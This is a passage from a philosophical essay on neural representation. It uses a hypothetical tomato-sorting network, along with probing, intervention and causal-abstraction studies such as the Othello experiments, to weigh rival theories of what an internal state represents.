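However, the existential reading can make an output true by luck. If a ripe tomato sits under the capped camera while noise sets off *h*, "there is a ripe tomato here" is true, although nothing about the tomato reached the sensor. Philosophers call the human equivalent a veridical hallucination. The existential reading also leaves the meaning of "unripe" unclear. The sorter has to output something for an empty belt. Both possible outputs are false if "unripe" means that there is an unripe tomato here, but "unripe" is correct if it means that there is no ripe tomato here. Every training picture contained a tomato, so training could not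 favour either meaning. On Evans's reading we don't have to choose, because with no source object neither output is true or false.

The two readings also disagree when the source object is not in the expected place. Suppose a mirror shows the camera a ripe tomato on the neighbouring belt while an unripe one lies on the camera's own belt, so the gate lets the unripe one through. On Evans's reading, "ripe" is about the neighbouring tomato and is true of it. On the existential reading, it is false. The existential reading is therefore better for counting bad deliveries, but it would mislead someone looking for the fault, because the camera and the network worked correctly.

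In *Thought Without Illusion*, Aasen examines the view, held by Evans and John McDowell, that some thoughts cannot exist without the object they are about. On this view, a person who hallucinates a tomato and tries to think "that tomato is ripe" has only the illusion of a thought. Still, on Evans's account of informational states, the person can be in a state that has predicative content but is of nothing. *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* defends a more radical claim, the Null View, on which certain hallucinations present the person with neither an object nor any sensible quality, such as redness. This claim is about experience, and it gives no reason to deny that the lens-cap output ascribes ripeness, since the label and the gate work the same way as for any other "ripe".

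### How much garbling a link survives

Evans required a reliable mechanism and allowed for occasional malfunctions, but he set no limit on how badly a particular output could go wrong. We can see what a limit might look like by adding a fault that reverses the sorter's outputs at random. If it reverses a share *ε* of them, the proportion that match the tomato's ripeness is

0.9(1 − *ε*) + 0.1*ε* = 0.9 − 0.8*ε*.

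| Outputs reversed | Outputs that match ripeness | Bits carried about ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.53 |

By Dretske's standard, the outputs had no link to ripeness even without the fault. Measured in bits, some link remains unless the fault reverses exactly half the outputs. If it reverses all of them, nine in ten are false but the link is as strong as before the fault, so the number of false outputs is a poor guide to the strength of the link.

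The outputs in the 50% row carry 0 bits, but they can still be of something. If a log recorded which outputs the fault reversed, an engineer could use it to undo every reversal and recover the full 0.53 bits. Each output derived from its tomato, and the random reversals only hid the connection. The jammed unit's output also carries 0 bits, but no log could make it informative, because it never depended on the tomato. This is a good reason to ask about dependence separately from the amount of information, and it fits Evans's idea that garbled information is still the same information.

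The amount of information also depends on which occasions we count. If the fault reverses half the outputs for one minute in an eight-hour day, the amount for the whole day barely changes, but the amount for that minute is 0. The same issue arises for Evans, who allows occasional malfunctions but doesn't say over what period the mechanism has to be reliable.

Rubner comes closest to proposing a limit. To accommodate the angle experiment, he suggests that a state can represent a property only if it correlates with one close to that property, within a margin of error. An error of 3° is then acceptable. But this restricts which property a type of state can represent, not how inaccurate one instance of it can be. It is also hard to apply to "ripe" and "unripe", which have no scale of distance between them.

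The difficulty is clearest when a fault replaces some of the picture's pixels with random values. If it replaces 1% of them, the output is clearly of the tomato, but if it replaces all of them, the output is like the noise behind the lens cap. Evans doesn't say at what point a garbled output becomes an output of nothing, and there may be no sharp boundary. For a particular output, though, we can repeat the test with the same random pixels and different tomatoes. If some tomatoes change the output, it still derives from the tomato. If none do, the tomato was in view but made no difference, as with the jammed unit.

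## Testing whether the system uses the state

Running different tomatoes past the camera shows whether the sorter's output depends on the tomato, but not which internal states that dependence runs through. A probe doesn't show this either, because it would do equally well on *h* and on the disconnected unit *g*. To tell such units apart without tracing every connection, a researcher has to change their activations and see what happens to the output.

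### What job does a representation do?

A state that affects the output may still not be a representation. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks anyone who posits an internal representation to explain how it functions as one. He calls this the *job description challenge*. A biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump, but can explain only that the part absorbs a certain chemical, has described a sponge. Similarly, a theorist who explains only that a state reliably follows one thing and causes another has described a causal relay. Relays are so common that if they counted as representations, nearly every machine would be full of representations.

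The challenge is separate from the question of where content comes from. A compass needle gets its content from its dependence on magnetic north. But someone could understand that dependence perfectly and still not know that people use the needle to find their way, which is what makes it a representation. A network has no person inside it to read its states, so a theory has to explain in mechanical terms how the network uses them. Ramsey thinks this is possible for internal states that work like maps, but that most newer theories of cognition, including those based on neural networks, fail the challenge. He compares their continued use of the idea of representation to Copernicus's use of solid spheres. In Ptolemy's system the spheres held the stars in place as they circled the Earth, and Copernicus kept them although the stars in his system no longer moved.

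In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) replies that learned networks do meet the challenge. He agrees that a reliable response isn't enough, since certain cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar but are merely receptors. He argues that the layered structure of an image-recognition network matches how visible things are built from parts. He also argues that a representation can do its job when the thing it represents is absent. In a 2019 experiment, researchers used light to activate chosen neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that wasn't there.

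The mouse experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a relay also has its usual effect when something other than its usual cause triggers it. If someone bends the metal strip in a thermostat by hand, the heating comes on even in a warm room. The argument from structure answers Ramsey more directly, since he asks for map-like structure. But it gives little support for calling *h* a representation, because *h* is a single on-or-off state with no parts to arrange. By Ramsey's standard, *h* is probably a relay, however it performs under intervention. On a less demanding theory such as Shea's, *h* is a representation if its information helps explain how the sorter performs its task, and interventions can provide evidence that it does.

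### Content that nothing uses yet

In *Representation and Unexploited Content*, Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006) argue against theories that make content depend on use, such as Millikan's, which derives content from what a state's consumers have done with it. They hold that a system can have a representation before it has learned to exploit everything in it. For example, a hiker might own a map for years before she learns to read contour lines. Her routes then improve because the heights were on the map all along. If the heights had become part of the map's content only when she began to use them, their presence could not explain what she learned.

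The engineers could similarly connect *g* to a second gate and train only the new connection, which would learn quickly because *g* already separates the tomatoes. Baker and colleagues describe a medical case in which brain activity that correlates with an intended movement, but doesn't drive any muscle, could be ideal for controlling a robotic arm. But they also mention research on macaques which suggests that such devices work best with well-established patterns, presumably because the brain already uses them.

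The information in *g* is enough to explain why the new gate would learn quickly, so we don't need to suppose that *g* had content before the engineers connected it. It is also hard to see what would have made *g* wrong at that time. The hiker's map could be wrong before the hiker used it because its makers drew it to show heights. Cummins and colleagues need another standard for states that nobody made to show anything, and they look for it in the match between a representation's structure and the structure of what it represents. But *g*, like *h*, is a single unit and has too little structure for this to help. We therefore have no good reason to say that *g* had unused content, although it did carry unused information.

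### Three criteria and three interventions

Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She intends these as building blocks that many theories share, not as a complete definition, and gives a procedure for testing them:

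1. Divide the system into an upstream part, which turns the input into a list of activations *v*, and a downstream part, which turns *v* into the output. In a language model, these could be the layers below and above *v*.
2. Train probes to read the property *Z* from *v*. If they succeed on new inputs, *v* meets the Information criterion.
3. *Ablate*: change *v* so that it carries less information about *Z*, and leave the rest of its information alone. If the output gets worse in the expected way, the system uses the information.
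4. *Modify*: change *v* so that it indicates a different value of *Z*, again leaving the rest alone. A proposed explanation of the system should predict the new output.
5. *Correct*: take an input that the system gets wrong and change *v* so that it indicates the true value of *Z*. If the output improves in the expected way, *v* misrepresented *Z*.

The difficulty is that what matters is how the downstream part reads *v*, and researchers don't know how it does so. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for it. Let *p<sub>Z</sub>*(*v*) be the probabilities that a probe gives to the possible values of *Z*, and let *v*′ be the changed activations. An intervention counts as an ablation if

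*H*(*p<sub>Z</sub>*(*v*′)) > *H*(*p<sub>Z</sub>*(*v*)),

where *H* is entropy, so the probe has to become less certain. An intervention modifies *v* towards a chosen answer *q* if

*D*(*q* ‖ *p<sub>Z</sub>*(*v*′)) < *D*(*q* ‖ *p<sub>Z</sub>*(*v*)),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When *q* is the true answer, the modification is a correction. Both kinds of intervention must also leave the readings of every other property *Y* nearly unchanged:

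*D*(*p<sub>Y</sub>*(*v*) ‖ *p<sub>Y</sub>*(*v*′)) ≈ 0.

These conditions must hold for every successful probe that might plausibly read *v* as the downstream part does. Harding does not specify exactly which probes those are, but she provisionally suggests that they should be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires.

She illustrates "the expected way" with an example. After "the man with the children", a language model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention that removes information about singular and plural leaves both near 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the intervention has damaged something, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

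### Intervening on the sorter

In the tomato sorter, everything from the pixels to *h* is upstream, and the output unit is downstream. The table shows how many of the 1,000 tomatoes the sorter labels correctly after interventions on each unit.

| Intervention | Correct, changing *h* | Correct, changing *g* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 900 |
| Silence the unit | 500 | 900 |
| Shuffle its activations among the tomatoes | about 500 | 900 |
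| Reverse it for every tomato | 100 | 900 |
| Correct it on the 100 errors | 1,000 | 900 |

Silencing *h* makes the sorter output "unripe" for every tomato, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. It loses 450 correct answers on ripe tomatoes and gains 50 on unripe ones. Silencing *g* changes nothing, so the sorter uses *h* and not *g*.

But silencing *h* is not an ablation by Harding's definition. A probe that reads *h* assigns 90% probability to "unripe" whenever *h* is off, so silencing *h* makes it indicate "unripe" every time. The probe's confidence is just as high when *h* is on, so neither setting of this on-or-off unit would make the probe less certain. Shuffling comes closer to the purpose of an ablation. It gives each tomato the activation that belonged to another, so across the batch *h* carries almost no information about ripeness. The sorter is still right about half the time,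 but it now mislabels roughly equal numbers of ripe and unripe tomatoes, as we would expect if it had lost information rather than been pushed towards a single answer.

To correct *h*, we switch it on for the 50 ripe green-skinned tomatoes and off for the 50 unripe tomatoes that activated it. All 100 errors disappear because the output follows *h*. Whatever label we count as correct, setting *h* to match it makes the sorter give that label. If we score the sorter by the red display instead, it made only 10 errors, and setting *h* to match redness would remove all of them. Correction shows that the errors pass through *h*, but it can't show that ripeness is the property *h* misrepresents, because we chose ripeness as the standard for scoring the outputs.

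Harding accepts this limit and stipulates the task. She also allows that when researchers can't intervene on one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which one the state represents. Ripeness and redness are such a case, because any change to *h* alters what probes decode about both. Correcting a state is more informative further from the output. In Harding's example, "John danced waltzes across the room", changing the encoding of "waltzes" from verb to noun halfway through the model isn't guaranteed to make the model classify the sentence as grammatical. If it does, that is evidence that the model had misrepresented the word as a verb.

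### How interventions mislead

A system can use a state and still become more accurate when that state is silenced. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 tomatoes are unripe, and *h* responds to ripe and unripe tomatoes at the same rates as before. The sorter labels 45 ripe and 855 unripe tomatoes correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. With *h* silent, it labels every tomato unripe, and its accuracy rises to 95% even though it was using *h* for every tomato. Checking which outputs change when *h* is silenced is a better test of use.

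An intervention can also damage information that the researcher meant to leave intact. In another of Harding's examples, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and ranks "waves" above "wave". A researcher removes information about which nouns are singular, and the model no longer ranks either word higher. But if the intervention also damaged information about which noun is the subject, the result doesn't show that the model was using the information the researcher meant to remove.

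*Iterative null space projection* is a common method for removing a property from a system's activations. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect the property, removes every direction that the probe reads, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer detect the property. If other properties share those directions, the method damages them too. It may also remove too little, since a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. One control is to remove the same number of random directions and see whether performance falls as much.

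An intervention may also push the activations far outside their normal range, where the later layers behave strangely. This risk grows with the number of layers downstream. Researchers can instead copy in activations from a different input, which come from normal operation. But Harding points out that this assumes the network represented the second input correctly and that the two inputs differ only in the property under study.

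Finally, backup pathways can make a state that the system uses look idle. Suppose the engineers rewire the sorter so that it outputs "ripe" when either *h* or *g* fires. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, but silencing both lowers accuracy to 50%. A state can also look idle when it is stored for later use. Baker and colleagues mention neurons that hold something in working memory that turns out not to be needed. The memory system is using those neurons, although behaviour doesn't show it. So when an intervention has no effect, that is weak evidence that the system doesn't use the state, unless we can check the wiring, as we can with *g*.

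### A network that learned Othello

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips the trapped discs. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network received only lists of squares, with no information about the rules, the board or the colours of the discs.

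After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. The second network's error rate on the excluded games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network, compared with about 26% for an untrained one. So training had added information about the board, though apparently not in a linear format.

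Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing what its activations indicated about a single square. They applied gradient descent to the activations instead of the weights, lowering the probe's loss for the edited board until the probe's output matched it, and did the same in later layers. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged.

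In Harding's terms, this is a modify intervention. The output shifted to the moves that are legal on the edited board, which random damage would be unlikely to produce. Li and colleagues also edited boards into positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach. On those positions the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network can't have seen them in training, so memory of past games doesn't explain the result. The board is also a better candidate than *h* for the map-like structure that Ramsey requires, since it has many squares that can vary separately.

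Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for both players, and its activations indicate whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same activation means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for colour would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear probes trained to predict ownership were over 99% accurate in the later layers. Simply adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, changed the predicted moves about as precisely as the earlier method.

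Karvonen (2024) found a similar linear board in a language model trained on chess games, and could also change the model's moves by editing that board. Other work raises doubts about how general the Othello network's knowledge of the game is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks treat two lists of moves alike when both lead to the same position. The Othello network trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, even though nearly all its moves were legal. The 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports evidence that the network works out the board from many local rules, each for a particular arrangement of discs. This suggests that the network lacks a single general procedure for updating the board, but it doesn't undermine the finding that later layers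 use the board.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The Othello experiments tested one variable, the board. A full explanation of a network usually involves several steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, who take up Harding's criteria, distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the network from one whose steps also match what happens inside it. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test for the second kind. The researcher writes down an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and pairs each variable with some part of the network. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*:

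1. Run the algorithm and the network on input B, and record the value of one variable and the activations paired with it.
2. Run both on input A, but replace that variable and those activations with the ones from B.
3. Check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output.

The share of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Suppose the algorithm for the sorter is "find out whether the tomato is red, and if so output 'ripe'", and we pair its colour variable with *h*. If we copy *h* from tomato B into a run on tomato A, the output depends on *h*'s activation for B. That activation matches B's colour for 990 of the 1,000 tomatoes, so the accuracy is 99%. If we pair the variable with *g* instead, the swap doesn't affect the network's output, and the accuracy is about 50%.

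In most networks, information about one variable is spread over many units. Researchers therefore transform the activations with an invertible function *φ*, called an *alignment map*, swap some of the transformed values, and then transform everything back. In most studies *φ* is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is an alignment map that matches the two perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers. Another is, roughly, that activations in each layer can lead to every possible output.

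For example, suppose the sorter has a third unit, *u*, which fires for tomatoes on the left half of the belt and has no outgoing connections. A contrived algorithm could use two variables. *P* is whether the tomato is on the left, and *Q* is whether exactly one of *h* and *u* fires. The algorithm outputs "ripe" if exactly one of *P* and *Q* is true. Its output always matches the sorter's because the position cancels out.

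Let *φ* turn the pair (*h*, *u*) into (*P*, *Q*). Its inverse sets *u* to match *P* and makes *h* fire if exactly one of *P* and *Q* is true. If we replace *P* or *Q* with its value from another tomato, the inverse map sets *h* so that the sorter gives the output the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, and would stay there for new tomatoes. Yet the algorithm treats position as a cause of the label, and position has no effect in the sorter. The effect in the test came from the map, which changed *h* whenever we changed *P*.

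A linear map can't do this. If *φ* is linear, *h*'s activation after a swap is *s* + *t*, where *s* is the contribution from the values paired with *P* and *t* is the contribution from those paired with *Q*. The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for true and false. To match the algorithm, *s*<sub>0</sub> + *t*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>0</sub> must both be above zero, while *s*<sub>0</sub> + *t*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>1</sub> must both be zero or less. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

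Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. One task was to decide which person a sentence is about to mention, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With powerful alignment maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in language models with random weights and in small trained models that couldn't do the task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of objects, non-linear maps reached over 80% in random networks. Such a map resembles a probe that is too powerful, because it performs computation that the researcher then credits to the network.

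### Which maps to allow

The obvious way to restore the test is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable if networks store information along directions in their activations. Sutter and colleagues trace this claim, called the *linear representation hypothesis*, to Alain and Bengio (2016). Harding defends linearity as a provisional limit on probes, because there is some evidence that even highly non-linear networks read information linearly. The Othello network also supports the restriction, because its apparently non-linear format turned out to be a linear format for a different property.

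But Sutter and colleagues point out that networks compute non-linear functions, so in principle they need not store everything linearly, and cite several recent studies that found non-linear formats. A researcher using a linear map would miss these and could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't implement an algorithm that it does. Baker and colleagues add that linear decoding may be too strict for brains, because single neurons can compute non-linear functions. It may also be too lenient, because each neuron connects to relatively few others and may be unable to read a direction that is spread over many cells.

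The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that linear maps may miss what is there, while unrestricted maps find whatever the researcher looks for. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest judging such explanations by how well they help us predict and generalise. That is a sensible aim, but the silly algorithm also passes this test on new tomatoes, so new examples of the same kind aren't enough. We would also have to test a prediction that doesn't go through the map, for example by moving a tomato from left to right and seeing that the label stays the same.

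Comparing trained and untrained networks also helps. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to match the language models perfectly to the algorithm. A perfect match through a complex map is therefore poor evidence by itself, but a match is better evidence if a much simpler map works for the trained network and not for a random one.

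## Choosing between rival contents

The interventions show that the sorter uses *h*, but their results are equally consistent with *h* representing ripeness or redness. The state could also represent "ripe or red", which is the disjunction problem again, and neither the information link nor the evidence of use solves it.

The same unit gets a very different record under each reading. Suppose that when *h* stays off, it denies whatever it asserts by firing. The 1,000 tomatoes then come out as follows:

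| Content of *h* | False alarms | Misses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ripe or red | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Ripe and red | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Red | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A picture of the kind that sets off *h* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the content with the fewest errors always leads to the last row, where *h* can never be wrong and so isn't a representation. We therefore need some other reason to prefer one row.

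### The frog and the bacteria

The function of *h* is an obvious guide to what it represents, but it can be compatible with more than one answer. A frog, for example, feeds itself by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Philosophers disagree about whether the visual state that triggers the snap represents a fly, frog food, or something small, dark and moving.

Fodor imagined a habitat in which all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies would benefit a frog as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection would give us no reason to call the frog's internal state a detector of one rather than the other. If we picked a description ourselves, the content would depend on our choice.

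The problem remains even if the properties do not always occur together. The frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, get nutrients and so survive. Selection favoured the detector because of this whole sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Neander's example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen. They could then move to higher ground, eat richer pasture and resist disease better. Each of these effects helped the new haemoglobin spread, so each could be counted as its function. Similarly, *h* lowered the loss by responding to redness and thereby getting the label "ripe" right.

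Dretske's bacteria also raise the question of whether a state represents a distant condition or a nearby one. Low oxygen is the distant condition that matters to the bacteria, and the local magnetic field is the nearby one that moves their internal magnets. Any selection for detecting low oxygen was also selection for detecting the magnetic field. We might accept that bacteria represent nothing, but the problem also arises for people. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not a pattern of light on the retina, since they are willing to walk over and sit on it.

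A second way of detecting the distant condition would not settle what the state represents. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing dim light, their state might still represent "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore proposed that a creature represents the distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby conditions could be the content. On this view, *h* can't represent ripeness, since its weights are fixed. But the proposal also seems to rule out representations from innate senses, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

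### Correlations and laws

Choosing the content with the strongest statistical dependence on the state favours "red" (0.93 bits) over "ripe" (0.53 bits), and a class of pixel patterns over both. Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. Similarly, removing the 90 tomatoes whose colour didn't match their ripeness would make "ripe" and "red" tie, although nothing in the sorter's network had changed.

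Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and later revised, ignores frequencies and asks which causal laws depend on which. It is called *asymmetric dependence*. A state means *X* if:

1. It is a law that *X*s cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because *X*s do, and *X*s do not cause it only because the other thing does.
3. This dependence holds at the present time and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

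Foxes set off someone's "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but foxes could stop without any change in the response to dogs. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes a dog salivate because food did so earlier, even though the salivation doesn't mean food.

The theory favours "red" over "ripe" as the content of *h*. Ripe tomatoes set off *h* only because they are red. If *h* stopped responding to red things, ripe tomatoes would no longer set it off. But if farmers switched to a variety that stays green when ripe, red things would still set it off. Because the theory depends on what would happen in such cases, it can favour "red" even though redness and ripeness always went together in training, which is an advantage over theories that rely on history.

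Unfortunately, the same reasoning implies that *h* means "reddish pixels" rather than "red". Red tomatoes set off *h* only because they produce reddish pixels. Under a green lamp they would stop producing them, but reddish pixels would still set off *h*. Having several routes to a state doesn't solve this problem. If a dog can set off a state by its look or by its bark, each route works without the other, and there may be no single law on which all the others depend. The theory would then give the state no content.

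The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three more objections. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a well-placed electrode could presumably cause almost any brain state, whether or not dogs or anything else also caused it, which violates the second condition. An engineer can likewise switch *h* on by hand, so the interventions that show *h* is in use would also show that it has no content.

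Another objection concerns things that nobody can tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once couldn't distinguish them and called both "jade". If either mineral had stopped triggering a person's "jade" state, the other would have stopped too. Because the dependence runs in both directions, the theory implies that the state means neither mineral. It also implies that the state doesn't mean jade in general, since the law connecting jade to the state would hold or fail together with the laws for each mineral.

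The last objection is that the theory needs to explain why foxes should affect a brain state only because dogs do. We can't answer that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, because that assumes the meaning the theory was supposed to explain. The sorter avoids this objection because we can trace the connections from the pixels to *h* without mentioning meaning. However, those connections also lead to "reddish pixels" as the content of *h*.

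### What made the state useful

Millikan's theory gives a more distant content. The frog's snapping mechanism is the consumer of the visual state, and it fed ancestral frogs only when food was in front of them. The state therefore means that there is frog food here now. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response helps a monkey survive when the corresponding predator is near.

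In the sorter, the output "ripe" succeeded in training when the tomato was ripe, because the labels recorded ripeness. So *h* means "ripe" and makes 100 errors. The theory also explains why the content isn't about pixels. A pattern of pixels is of no use to someone who wants a ripe tomato, just as light and retinal images don't feed a frog.

But a frog's success depends on oxygen, gravity, the fly being free of disease and no crow standing nearby. Does the state mean "healthy food, with no crow about"? Defenders of Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity because these are present whether or not the state occurs. Millikan argues that nothing reaching the frog's eye carried information about the disease or the crow, so the visual system can't have had the function of tracking them. By the same reasoning, *h* doesn't mean "ripe and free of worms" if the worms don't show in the picture.

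Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu is a harder case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things set off. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. Pietroski thinks it plainly means "red". These kimu would run towards a red flag planted among snorf, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one.

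Millikan accepts the result but replies that what a state represents can differ from what sets it off. Nobody can see nutritional value, so if a state could represent only what sets it off, a tortoise could never represent something as food. The 40 red unripe tomatoes all set off *h*, but Millikan would expect that, because redness is how *h* detects ripeness. On her view, such a result shows what *h* responds to but isn't evidence against the content "ripe".

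Neander disagrees, holding that the frog's state means "something small, dark and moving", because that is what its visual system evolved to respond to, and that the kimu represent red. A frog can still make mistakes on this account, as when one with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander also argues that vision science needs the contents she assigns, since it usually explains how an animal detects surface features before explaining anything deeper.

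Neander adds a condition to rule out contents that are too near. If evolution selected a system for responding both to an object and to the light from it, the content is the object, provided that responding to the light was a means of responding to the object and not vice versa. By this condition, the content of *h* is "red" rather than "reddish pixels".

It is less clear that Neander's condition favors "red" over "ripe". Tomatoes turn red because they ripen, whereas being nutritious doesn't make a fly dark. If "ripe" refers to the stage of development that turns the skin red, then *h* responded to ripeness by responding to redness, and the condition gives "ripe". If "ripe" means sweet and soft, then sweetness and redness are separate effects of ripening, *h* never responded to sweetness, and the content is "red". So the theory gives an answer only once we specify the candidate contents more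 precisely.

Any theory that ties content to what a state tracks may also rule out some errors that seem possible. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, gives the example of colour. If objects turned out to have no colours, our experiences of colour would always have been wrong, and in the same way each time. Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. The 40 errors on red unripe tomatoes are less of a problem for Millikan's theory, because *h* also had many successes from which to get its content, while a state that had never been right would have none.

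### The content that explains the task

On Shea's theory, the content of *h* depends on which of the facts it carries information about best explains how the sorter performs its task. If the task is to label ripe tomatoes "ripe", the correlation between *h* and ripeness explains the 450 successes directly. The correlation with redness explains them only if we add that most red tomatoes are ripe, so the theory favours "ripe" as the content.

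The content of *h* depends on the rest of the system. If the engineers add a firmness sensor, so that the output is "ripe" only when *h* fires and the tomato is soft, it becomes more natural to say that *h* represents redness and that the sorter computes ripeness from colour and firmness together, even though none of the weights into *h* have changed. The content also depends on the task. Shea allows functions that come from design as well as from selection and learning, so if the firm redesigned the sorter for its all-red display, *h* could come to mean "red". Critics have asked whether Shea's theory also faces Millikan's problem with diseased flies, since many conditions help explain any success.

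### Mirroring the structure of the world

The theories so far take one state at a time. Another approach looks at a set of states and asks whether the relations among them mirror the relations among the things they represent. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend this idea using the cognitive maps of rats. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire at particular places, and the firing rates and the strengths of the connections between cells correspond to distances. Lee and Calder list four conditions for a representation of this kind:

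- Its structure corresponds to something relevant to the task.
- The correspondence guides what the system does.
- The system can use it when the thing it represents is absent, as when a rat plans a route.
- The system can detect a mismatch.

As a single on-or-off unit, *h* has too little structure to qualify. But suppose the engineers replace it with a unit whose activation varies by degrees, and test it on three tomatoes:

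| Tomato | Redness | Days until ripe | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |

Redness and ripeness put the tomatoes in the same order but space them differently. The activations rise in equal steps, as redness does, whereas the number of days until ripe falls by 8 and then by 2. If the sorter uses the spacing, this is a reason to prefer "how red" to "how close to ripe".

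The same three activations also match three equally spaced lamp posts. Matching structures are so easy to find that if structure alone fixed content, there would be what Mark Sprevak calls "massive indeterminacy". Lee and Calder describe two solutions. One uses structure to explain why something is a representation, and uses another theory, such as Millikan's, to determine what it represents. The other uses the task to determine what is represented. It distinguishes the *target*, which the system is using the representation to deal with, from the content. For example, if a rat in a new maze is using a map of the old one, the target is the new maze and the content is the layout of the old one. The map is accurate to the extent that the two match.

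Both solutions rely on the system's task or function, so neither avoids the dispute over whether *h* is for detecting redness or ripeness. Structure can help us choose from a short list of candidate contents, but we need something else to produce the list.

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto object that similarity doesn't amount to content. A scientist can make true or false claims about one thing by comparing it with another, but it doesn't follow that either represents the other. Lee and Calder answer that the rat succeeds because its map matches the maze and fails when the map doesn't match, just as a tourist does with a map of the London Underground. If anyone insists that only agents have content, they are willing to call it "schmontent" instead. Their reply may be enough for cognitive science, but it doesn't help us decide what the content of *h* is.

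### Content as a way of modelling

Perhaps there is no single right answer. Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that we should ask what talk of representation does for scientists instead of what representation is. Someone who finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works might treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations. They can then use the structure of logic, which they already understand, to model the causes inside the machine. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. They describe one part, a pin in a slot, by the irregularity in the moon's motion that it reproduces.

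Richmond thinks neuroscientists use the idea of representation in the same way. When they say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between visible features and faces as a model of what happens in the brain. On this view, the right content is whichever gives the best model for the purpose. Misrepresentations are then mostly cases that don't fit the pattern a scientist wants to explain, though some, such as seeing a face in an electrical outlet, are worth modelling themselves.

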